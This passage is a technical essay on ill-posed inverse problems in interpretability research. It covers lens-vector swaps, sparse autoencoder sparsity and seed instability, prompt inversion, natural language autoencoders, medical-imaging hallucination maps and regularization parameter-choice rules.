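Gurnee and colleagues also use lens vectors to change which item a model picks. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. After they swapped the soccer and rugby components of its hidden states, it answered "Rugby". In tests across many categories, such swaps brought the new item into the five most likely outputs 88 percent of the time.

The swap begins with a small inverse problem. Put the two lens vectors v_s and v_t side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and use the pseudoinverse V⁺ to find how much of each the hidden state contains:

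c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

The part of h outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is ρ. If p_s and p_t are their inner products with h, solving the two equations gives

c_s − c_t = (p_s − p_t) / (1 − ρ)

At a cosine of 0.95, the difference between the coordinates is 20 times the difference between the inner products. In the table, a change of 0.04 in one inner product reverses the reading.

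| Inner product, soccer | Inner product, rugby | Coordinate, soccer | Coordinate, rugby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

A researcher who reported the coordinates would say that the first state is mostly soccer and the second mostly rugby, although the inner products barely differ. (Relative to an error in h itself, the magnification is at most about 6, because two nearly parallel vectors pick up almost the same error.)

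The edit doesn't have this problem. Working out the second formula gives

h_new = h − (c_s − c_t)(v_s − v_t)

The difference between the coordinates is 20 times too sensitive, but it multiplies a vector only 0.32 long. For vectors of equal length, the two effects together make the swap a reflection, which flips the part of h along v_s − v_t and leaves the rest unchanged. A reflection preserves lengths, so the swap doesn't change the size of an error in h. In both rows of the table, the edit has a length of only 0.13 and exchanges the two inner products.

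Adding a ridge penalty would stabilize the reading but make the edit incomplete. With λ = 0.05 in the calculation of c, the difference between the coordinates halves, so the edit goes only halfway. In the first row, both inner products end up at 0.99, so the hidden state no longer represents either sport more strongly than the other.

The guarantee depends on the two vectors having equal length, and lens vectors can differ in length. If one is twice as long as the other and their cosine is 0.95, the edit can be 5.2 times as long as the part of h in their plane, compared with at most 2 times for vectors of equal length. Scaling both vectors to length 1 before the swap avoids this.

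Even a reflection depends on the direction v_s − v_t, which is hard to estimate when the two vectors are similar. An error of 0.05 in each vector can turn that direction by about 18 degrees. Fitting on different texts could therefore change which part of the hidden state the swap flips, even though the size of the edit stays bounded.

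## Splitting an activation into a few concepts and the choice of sparsity

A lens scores every token in the vocabulary, so near-synonyms often fill the top of its list, and the scores don't add up to the hidden state. To list the concepts in a hidden state, researchers instead write it as a sum of a few concept vectors. This raises the same problem as the tea, milk and chai example, where many sets of coefficients gave an exact answer because there were more vectors than dimensions.

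With the same three vectors, tea (1, 0), milk (0, 1) and chai (2, 1), there are many ways to reproduce a hidden state of (2, 1) exactly. One part chai works, as do two parts tea plus one part milk, and any weighted average of those two combinations. Forbidding negative coefficients rules out none of these. A limit of one concept leaves only chai, but a limit of two also allows tea with milk.

A theorem that David Donoho and Michael Elad published in 2003 gives a condition under which a limit of k concepts is enough. No hidden state has two different decompositions into k or fewer concepts if

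k < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between any two concept vectors. For k = 25, every pair would need a cosine below about 0.02. The vectors for "limit" and "Limit" are almost certainly closer than that. With token vectors, a sparsity limit therefore narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee a single answer.

### Gradient pursuit

There are about 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 25 tokens from 100,000, so nobody can test them all. Gradient pursuit, which Thomas Blumensath and Mike Davies published in 2008, builds the set one concept at a time. In a nonnegative version, all concept vectors have length 1, the coefficients c start at zero, and the residual r starts as the whole hidden state h. Each round has four steps:

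1. Take the inner product of r with every concept vector, and add the concept with the largest positive result to the active set.
2. Collect the inner products of r with the active concepts in a list d. Changing the coefficients in proportion to d reduces the squared error fastest.
3. Add s × d to the coefficients, where s = (r · Vd) / ‖Vd‖² and V has the active vectors as its columns. This s is the step that reduces the error most along d.
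4. Set any negative coefficients to zero and compute the new residual, r = h − Vc.

The search stops after k rounds. It never removes a concept from the active set to try another, so an early mistake can persist. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0, 0), "cat" is (0, 1, 0) and "pet" is (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), and the hidden state is exactly dog plus cat, (1, 1, 0). "Pet" has the largest inner product, 1.33, so it enters first. ("Dog" and "cat" then tie, and the table takes "dog".)

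| Rounds | Dog | Cat | Pet | Squared length explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0 | 1.33 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 1.14 | 92% |
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A related method, orthogonal matching pursuit, solves for all the active coefficients exactly in every round. It also starts with "pet" but reaches the correct answer in the third round, so the reading depends on the search method as well as on k.

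### The J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues apply gradient pursuit to the token vectors of the Jacobian lens. They define the J-space as the set of all nonnegative combinations of k lens vectors. A hidden state's J-space component is the nearest vector in this set, and the difference between the two is the remainder. The lens vectors typically span the whole residual stream, so the J-space is a small part of it only because k is limited.

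They call k "somewhat arbitrary" and usually keep it at or below 25. They base this limit on a comparison with chance, adding lens vectors to the decomposition until the next one improves the fit less than a vector from an equally large random set would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median stopping point is about 25.

Pursuit also produces errors like the one with "pet". Gurnee and colleagues note that it can select a concept closely related to one that is still forming, then select the correct concept a few layers later. When the model computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the vectors they grouped under the intermediate result 21 included those for 26, 29 and "twent".

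Their main test of the J-space used concept vectors. To compute each one, they recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. With k = 16, the J-space component held a median of 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance. They then repeated swaps like the one between soccer and rugby, using either the J-space component or the remainder of the concept vectors. Swaps along the J-space component brought the new item into the five most likely outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder and 88 percent for the lens vectors.

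Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all these changes to the same size. A component with 6 or 7 percent of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling enlarged it nearly four times as much as the remainder. The 59 and 5 percent are therefore results for parts of equal length, not for parts at their natural sizes. A second experiment partly addresses this difference in scaling. When they injected each part into the model and asked it to report any implanted thought, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

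### Which J-space claims depend on k

If the search finds the best fit, the share of variance explained has to rise with k, because allowing more vectors in the combination can only improve the fit. Some of that share comes from having many vectors to choose from. The best 16 of 100,000 random directions would account for about 6 percent of an arbitrary vector with 4,096 numbers, or a little over 2 percent of a vector with 10,000 numbers. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Sonnet 4.5's hidden states, so the 6 to 7 percent is hard to interpret on its own.

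For whole hidden states, Gurnee and colleagues subtract the share of variance that a random set of vectors of the same size explains, so their figure of at most 10 percent is what the lens vectors explain beyond chance. They measure it at the median stopping point, beyond which another lens vector typically adds less than a random one would, so a larger k shouldn't raise the figure much. The claim that the J-space accounts for little of the variance is therefore fairly safe.

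The evidence for limited capacity comes partly from an experiment that doesn't use k. The model read lists of 80 words. At each comma, the researchers counted how many of the words read so far were among the lens's top 25 tokens. With unrelated words, the count was about six across all the middle layers, and only one or two at a single layer. With related words, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. Changing the top-25 threshold didn't alter the main pattern. The capacity seems limited, but the figures of 25 vectors, six words and one or two words measure different things.

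The J-space's privileged role in verbal report could change more. In the appendices, the researchers vary how they compute the lens and how many texts they use, but they don't vary k in the concept-vector experiment. With k = 1, the J-space component would be a single lens vector, probably the concept's own, so its success rate might move from 59 percent toward 88 percent. The remainder would then include the vectors for related words, which might raise its success rate above 5 percent. A modest change in k is unlikely to eliminate the gap between 59 and 5 percent, but it could easily change the gap's size.

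A similar experiment with k = 25 found a smaller gap, using 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The researchers took a probe for that step and swapped its J-space component, which changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and this rate fell to 6 percent when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values. They chose these coordinates mainly from the same decomposition, so a larger k would hold more of them fixed and could make the remainder look even less important.

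Gurnee and colleagues report the effect of a larger k for one finding. Removing the ten strongest lens vectors in some of the middle layers made the model describe its experience in more mechanical language while still writing coherently. Removing more vectors, or intervening in later layers, tended to make the text less coherent. Only a limited range of settings therefore changes the experiential language without making the text less coherent.

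### Sparse autoencoders and the L1 penalty

In the J-space, k affects only the choice and coefficients of vectors that the lens has already fixed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also learns the vectors, so its sparsity setting can change the concepts themselves. It is a small network with two parts:

a = σ(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec a + b

The encoder turns the hidden state h into a long list a of feature activations, and σ sets most of them to zero. The columns of W_dec, called the dictionary, are the feature vectors. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to bring the reconstruction close to h. L0 is the average number of features active per token.

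The language-model SAEs of 2023 controlled L0 with an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the activations to the squared error. For a single feature vector of length 1 whose inner product with the hidden state is p, the activation that minimizes this loss is p − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a true activation of 5 becomes 4.5, and one of 0.4 becomes 0. L1 subtracts a fixed amount, whereas ridge multiplies each component by a fraction. L1 therefore sets weak features to exactly zero and makes strong ones too small. In 2024 Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey called this shrinkage feature suppression.

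Newer designs avoid most of it. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations for each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest ones across a batch of tokens, so L0 can average a non-integer such as 1.8. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalizes the number of features that exceed their thresholds. The researcher still has to choose L0 in all of these designs, either directly or through a penalty.

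### How a low L0 merges concepts

Suppose 40 percent of texts mention only a court, another 40 percent mention a court and a plaintiff, and the rest mention neither. The two concepts have perpendicular directions, and each has a strength of 1 when mentioned. An SAE has two features but can use only one feature per text.

| The two features | Squared error, court only | Squared error, both | Average over all texts |
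|---|---|---|---|
| Court; plaintiff | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 court + 0.4 plaintiff; plaintiff | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Court; court + plaintiff | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers in the first two rows come from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which uses them to show that training favors the mixed feature over the correct one. The last row gives the combination its own feature and does even better. A researcher would then find no feature for "plaintiff" alone, although the model represents that concept separately.

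Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that training moves away from the correct dictionary, even if it starts there, when some inputs contain a concept whose feature has been displaced by a stronger one. Tilting the stronger feature toward that concept by a small amount ε reduces the error on those inputs in proportion to ε, while the error on all other inputs grows only in proportion to ε². A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error.

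Their toy experiments with known concepts support this. In one, five concepts are each present 40 percent of the time, so the true L0 is 2. An SAE with L0 = 2 recovered them perfectly. With L0 = 1.8, an SAE that started from the correct features mixed one concept into the other four. The mixing had the same sign as that concept's correlation with the others, and there was no mixing when they were uncorrelated. The proof predicts only positive mixing, but it assumes an SAE without the bias terms b and b_enc. A bias can absorb a missing concept's average contribution, which would explain the difference.

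A larger toy model had 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. Every feature was mixed when L0 was set to 5, but many were still correct when it was set to 18. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training didn't fully repair the features, while lowering it from 20 to 11 did.

These errors also undermine a standard way of comparing SAEs. Researchers often plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the method with the lower error. At L0 = 5, the mixed SAE had an error of 2.73 and the correct dictionary 4.88, so researchers using this comparison would reject the correct dictionary.

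### Choosing L0

If many features contain a piece of the same concept, their vectors point in more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore trained SAEs at many values of L0 and compared the average absolute cosine between pairs of feature vectors. In the larger toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but the curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a long stretch. In both models the cosines rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance also peaked at an L0 near 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks in which a probe may use only a few features. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

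This is good evidence that many SAEs use too few features for probing, but weaker evidence that 200 is the true number of concepts, since nobody knows a language model's true concepts. The argument for the cosine measure also assumes that the true concepts are perpendicular. The measure still roughly worked when the toy concepts overlapped slightly at random, but related concepts such as "cat" and "dog" may overlap systematically. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong, especially ones that are too low.

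The best L0 also depends on other settings. When the SAE had only 25 features for the 50 toy concepts, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6. In Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some features and too low for others. JumpReLU, with its separate thresholds, did much better than BatchTopK at high L0 on the classification tasks, and in the toy model a wide range of penalties led to roughly the true L0.

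Researchers have also tried to choose L0 automatically. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted it during training to minimize the cosines, which worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models. AFA adds features for each input until their combined length is close to the input's, but this tends to give a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical. A third approach treats each SAE as a compression scheme and selects the one that gives the shortest description of the data. However, it can only compare SAEs that reconstruct about equally well, and SAEs of the same size but different L0 usually don't.

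A common reply is that L0 has no correct value because different levels suit different purposes. Someone labeling features by hand wants a short list per token, while someone feeding the reconstruction back into the model needs enough features to preserve the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues' use of 10, 16 and 25 lens vectors for different tasks fits this view. The reply is reasonable when the claim is only that a decomposition is useful, but it is less convincing for steering, because adding a mixed feature to a hidden state shifts several concepts at once, possibly in a combination that never occurs in training.

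### Different random seeds, different features

Whether a correct L0 exists depends partly on whether a model has one definite list of concepts for an SAE to find. If it does, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should find much the same list. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) gave some early support for this, reporting that training was robust to a change of seed at several layers and sparsity settings.

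In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement. They trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, then paired the features of one SAE with those of another to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this measure, two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of their features, and two with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

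The 0.7 threshold is also a choice, but a somewhat different cutoff probably wouldn't change the conclusion, because the cosines fell into a high group and a low group. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, which helps reconcile these results with the earlier ones. The L1 penalty makes activations too small, but that doesn't imply that the features are less reproducible.

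Overlap between seeds also fell as Paulo and Belrose raised k. This seems to conflict with the advice to use a higher L0, because SAEs should agree more if raising L0 brings them closer to one true dictionary. The two papers studied different models and different kinds of activation, so they don't directly contradict each other, but choosing L0 by agreement between seeds might give a much lower value than choosing it by probing. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good L0, since two SAEs with too low an L0 could merge the same correlated concepts.

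Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A feature's absence from one SAE is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the hidden states but does not list all of the model's own features.

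Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface forms. In a synthetic model, though, different SAEs recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different features, much as equal singular values determine a subspace but not the individual singular vectors in it. A researcher could therefore reproduce a finding about the whole subspace with another seed, but not necessarily one about a single feature in it.

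## Reconstructing inputs and descriptions from activations

Some methods look for an input that would have produced a given activation, or for a sentence that describes the activation. Many inputs or sentences may fit equally well, so these methods need a preference for some over others. Early work on images used an explicit penalty with an adjustable strength. In newer work on text, the preference comes from a language model, and researchers can't simply reduce its strength.

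### Searching for an image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know how much of a picture survives at each layer of an image classifier. They recorded the activations Φ₀ that a picture produced at one layer. Then they started from random noise and used gradient descent to find an image x that minimizes

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_size × size(x) + λ_rough × roughness(x)

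where Φ(x) is the activations that x produces. Size is the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values, which keeps them in a normal range. Roughness is the sum of squared differences between neighboring pixels.

Without penalties, the problem has too many solutions. The classifier, a version of AlexNet, reduces each image from about 155,000 numbers to 1,000. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the roughness penalty very weak, they got images that matched the activations closely but barely resembled natural ones. Stronger penalties gave recognizable images that matched less closely. The table shows the average mismatch over 100 photographs, as a percentage of the typical distance between the activations of two different photographs.

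| λ_rough | First layer | First fully connected layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 14.2 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 40.8 | 18.6 | 8.5 |

"Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them" set the weight of its smoothness penalty to 0.5 for the first six layers, 5 for the next six and 50 for the last eight, values chosen partly by eye to produce meaningful images. The reconstructions get fuzzier with depth, and the paper concludes that the deepest layers keep only a sketch of the picture. That may well be right, but the penalty also rose a hundredfold, so the fuzziness doesn't come from the network alone. Showing every layer at all three settings would separate the two causes.

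The follow-up *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) applied the same penalties to the search for an image that excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible, which researchers now call feature visualization. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert described the same tradeoff in *Feature Visualization* (2017). With no regularization, the search finds noisy patterns that excite the unit but don't look like anything recognizable. Strong regularization gives realistic images, but may add things that merely tend to accompany the feature. For example, a preference for realistic photographs might produce an image of a whole dog for a unit that responds only to ears.

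In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose feature visualizations show arbitrary pictures unrelated to how the units respond to ordinary images. They also found that an unmodified network processes visualizations quite differently from natural images. In 2024, Dilyara Bareeva and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can plant a false visualization without changing the architecture. Visualizations can mislead even without tampering, but these attacks show that a convincing picture is weak evidence of how a unit responds to ordinary images.

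### A unique answer can still be fragile

Unlike images, text prompts are discrete, and there are only finitely many of a given length. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer almost surely maps different prompts to different hidden states at the last token.

In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the hidden states of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct one set of weights that separates the two prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Randomly drawn weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same hidden state (a collision),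 and a finite number of gradient descent steps doesn't change that. The theorem requires smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, so rounding could in principle cause collisions, but they found none in a search of about 5 billion pairs of prompts.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts with an algorithm called SIPIT. It compares the hidden state at the first position with the states that candidate tokens would produce there, accepts the token that matches, and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds. SIPIT needs the hidden states at every position of a layer. The theorem implies that the state at the last position is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm for that to future work.

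Uniqueness is only one of Hadamard's conditions, and it doesn't imply stability. Suppose we give each letter a two-digit number and write a text as the digits after a decimal point. Every text then has its own number, so we can recover the text from the exact number. But the hundredth letter depends on the 199th and 200th decimal places, so a tiny error in the number can change that letter.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still recovers the input if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest states that different tokens could produce there. They prove only that this distance is above zero. To gauge its size, they measured the distances between the last-token states of 100,000 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart at the last layer but only 0.001 at the first. With two candidates that close together, an error just above 0.0005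 could make SIPIT choose the wrong token, and every later step would then start from the wrong text.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information can't be the reason a probe fails. This is true only in a sense too weak to tell us much about a model. If the hidden state determines the prompt, it also determines everything one could compute from the prompt, including whether its number of letters is prime. The theorem behind this claim also holds for untrained, random weights. For interpretability, the important questions are whether a reader with limited precision can extract the information and whether the model uses it.

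### Decoders that put activations into words

A description in ordinary language is easier to use than a list of tokens or features. Two early methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, insert an activation into a language model's processing in place of a token and let the model continue the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first fine-tunes the decoding model to answer questions about activations.

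The decoder adds its own regularization. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, note that minimizing an error plus λ times a penalty can be read as choosing the most probable answer, if the prior probability of each answer is proportional to exp(−λ × penalty). A roughness penalty therefore encodes the assumption that smooth images are more likely. A language model's prior over texts is far richer and is stored in billions of weights. If an activation determines that a text is about Korean history but not which chronicle it cites, a fluent decoder may name a chronicle anyway.

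In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether descriptions depend on activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT averaged 0.64 and Patchscopes 0.38 on questions such as which currency a country uses. The same model scored 0.64 when given only the original text and the question. Good scores on this benchmark therefore can't show that a decoder has read anything beyond the input.

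Li and colleagues next fine-tuned the target model, whose activations the decoder reads, on biographies of fictional people. When a person's attributes fitted the name, LIT gave the right country 72 percent of the time. Shuffling the attributes among people reduced this to 3 percent, and the decoder's answers then matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With invented names and invented attributes, both methods scored zero on every question.

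The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because a decoder can hardly produce an invented word it has never seen. Li and colleagues therefore also trained the decoder on invented people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. LIT then scored 0.15 to 0.33, about the same as a linear probe on the target's activations (0.18 to 0.38), so the activations may have contained little about these attributes. The reverse test, which used a decoder trained on the invented people and a target that was not, is more informative. LIT still scored 0.12 to 0.45. Guessing among few options explains some of that, but none of the knowledge can have come from the target.

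### Natural language autoencoders

In 2026, much of the discussion moved to a method that checks descriptions by reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the target model together. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. In their Claude models, the reconstruction explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

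This objective does not require the paragraphs to be true or even readable. In early runs without special preparation, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Mahendran and Vedaldi similarly got accurate but unnatural images when they used weak penalties. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent garbled text with a warm start and a penalty based on KL divergence. For the warm start, they ask Claude to guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text, then fine-tune both copies on these guesses. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

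*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* suggests a way to tell what such a bias contributes. Content is relatively well supported by evidence if it survives reasonable changes to the prior and changes predictably with the observation. Researchers have now tried changing both the prior and the observation in natural language autoencoders.

*how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, changes the prior. Its experiments use Qwen2.5-7B and alter only Claude's warm-start guesses. When every guess ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, training removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it used up space without helping reconstruction. False guesses were much harder to remove:

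| Warm start | Variance explained | Claims judged accurate, after warm start | Claims judged accurate, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Two autoencoders can therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well even though one makes accurate claims ten times as often as the other. One likely reason is that the last paragraph usually quotes the final token correctly, even in the false guesses. An autoencoder whose warm start used only that paragraph reached 0.67. Reconstruction then barely constrains most of the remaining text. This is a particular problem because, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, researchers validate released autoencoders with the same quantity they train them on.

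The experiment used a small model and little data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 does better. 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme were accurate, but only 24 percent of its claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and trusting claims that recur at neighboring tokens, because those claims were more often true.

Changing the activation gives more encouraging results. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Given activations from three such models on the same text, a verbalizer trained only on the original model gave three different answers. A decoder that only reconstructed the text would have given the same answer each time, and the verbalizer could not have learned the secrets in training. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues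 (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested.

These controls don't cover every use. In one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The verbalizer sometimes named the study, although its own training texts never mentioned it. But they had initialized the verbalizer from the audited model, so the name could have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than from the activation. This matters a great deal for a claim that a particular activation contained information about the study, but hardly at all for an auditor looking for anything hidden in the model.

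Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, answer part of Li and colleagues' criticism. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read the autoencoder's descriptions than when it read only the text, the baseline that Li and colleagues recommend. However, the warm start may have taught the verbalizer to mention properties that an ordinary model would not. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

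The length of training is a regularization parameter too. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose over the first 100 steps. With further training, the descriptions revealed the secret word more often but became less informative about a book's period and the methods behind mathematical answers, even though reconstruction kept improving. The descriptions became more accurate when Bazzani and Mossing added 50 steps in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. Applying the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

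Other researchers have worked on decoders that answer questions about activations, now often called activation oracles. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made them more convenient to use but only marginally more capable, and note that text reconstruction still makes them hard to evaluate. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, make the reconstruction an explicit first step by recovering the source text from an activation, then having a separate, frozen model answer questions about that text. This raised recovery of a text's gist by up to 17.1 percentage points over the best earlier method. Users can inspect the recovered text, but the method is designed to recover the model's input rather than its interpretation of that input.

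### Hallucination maps in medical imaging

Medical imaging has the same problem, but physicists at least know how the scanner works. To shorten a scan, a hospital can record fewer measurements and let a neural network fill in the rest. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, showed that deep learning typically makes such reconstruction unstable. Even a stable network can add structures to the image that the patient doesn't have.

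Bhadra and colleagues define these hallucinations with the singular value decomposition. Let H be the matrix that turns an image x into measurements g, and let H_k⁺ be its pseudoinverse truncated to k singular values. Any image then splits into a part that the scanner determines stably and a part that it doesn't:

measured part = H_k⁺Hx

null part = x − H_k⁺Hx

The measurement-space hallucination map is the reconstruction's measured part minus H_k⁺g, the truncated solution computed from the data. The null-space hallucination map is the reconstruction's null part minus the true image's null part, and it is set to zero wherever the reconstruction's null part is zero.

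Suppose a scanner records only the sum of two pixels. The true image is (3, 1), so the measurement is 4.

| Reconstruction | Measurement-space map | Null-space map |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the pseudoinverse | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

The second reconstruction fits the data exactly but exaggerates the contrast between the pixels. The pseudoinverse is also wrong, but its error is an omission, which Bhadra and colleagues don't count as hallucination. Computing the first map requires only the data, while computing the second map requires the true image.

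The definition depends on a cutoff, k. In the three-component example from the start, the naive solution gave 3 for a component whose true value was 1. With k = 3, that answer is the truncated solution, so by definition it contains no hallucination. With k = 2, the component belongs to the null part, and the map shows a hallucination of 2.

Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on simulated brain scans with a third of the usual measurements and no truncation. A network trained on 2,500 images of adult brains hallucinated visibly less on other adults' brains than two methods that used no training data, one of which used a roughness penalty. On children's brains, recorded with different scanners, the network lost this advantage and added false structures. The maps also separated hallucinations from other errors. One false structure appeared in all three methods' reconstructions but not in the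 null-space maps, because it came from noise in the measurements.

The first check is weaker for descriptions of activations because the reconstructor, which takes the scanner's role, is trained alongside the verbalizer and can adapt to its false claims, as it did after the false warm start. For the second check, researchers can compare claims about the prompt with the prompt itself, but they have no such reference for claims about what the model was thinking, the claims they most want to verify.

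## Rules from numerical analysis for choosing the parameter

Physicists and engineers who invert instrument data can set k or λ with a published parameter-choice rule. Melnyk and Neumayer sort these rules by their inputs. A priori rules use only the noise level δ, an upper limit on the length of the error in the data. A posteriori rules use both δ and the data, and heuristic rules use only the data.

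The simplest a priori rule for ridge sets λ equal to the noise level δ. The solution then approaches the true one as the noise shrinks to zero. This also holds for λ = 10δ, so convergence is little help in choosing λ at a particular noise level. The rules below are meant to choose better for a given dataset. The test case is the three-component example from the start, with singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.01, data (1, 0.45, 0.03), and an error of 0.02 in the last data entry.

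### The Picard plot

A Picard plot shows where noise begins to dominate the signal. For each singular direction, it plots the singular value σᵢ, the size of the data coefficient uᵢ · y, and their ratio, which is the size of the naive solution's coefficient. Hansen's *The L-curve and its use in the numerical treatment of inverse problems* states the discrete Picard condition behind the plot, which requires the coefficients of the exact data to decay faster than the singular values. When the condition holds, the true solution has little weight in the weakest directions, so suppressing them removes little of it.

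White noise, meaning independent errors of equal typical size, contributes about equally to every data coefficient. The coefficients of noisy data therefore fall until they reach the noise level and then stay there, while the singular values keep falling. An invented example shows the pattern:

| Direction | Singular value | Data coefficient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
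| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.011 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 4 |

The data coefficients level off at about 0.01, so the last two directions are probably noise and the first three are mostly signal. Direction 4 could be either. *Estimation of the Regularization Parameter in Linear Discrete Ill-Posed Problems* (2016) notes that coefficients in practice scatter too much to read the turning point off the plot unambiguously. It describes a statistical alternative that starts with the last few coefficients, adds earlier ones one at a time, and tests each time whether the set still looks normally distributed. The noise region ends at the first of ten consecutive failures.

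The Picard condition is an assumption about the true answer that can be false. In the three-component example, the exact data (1, 0.45, 0.01) fall no faster than the singular values, because the true third component is as large as the first. Any method that suppresses weak directions will then lose part of the true answer.

### Stopping at the noise level

Morozov's discrepancy principle rests on a simple observation, which *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) spells out. If the data contain an error of length δ, even the true solution misses them by δ, so there is no reason to fit them more closely than that. The rule is to take the most strongly regularized solution that satisfies

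‖Ax − y‖ ≤ τδ

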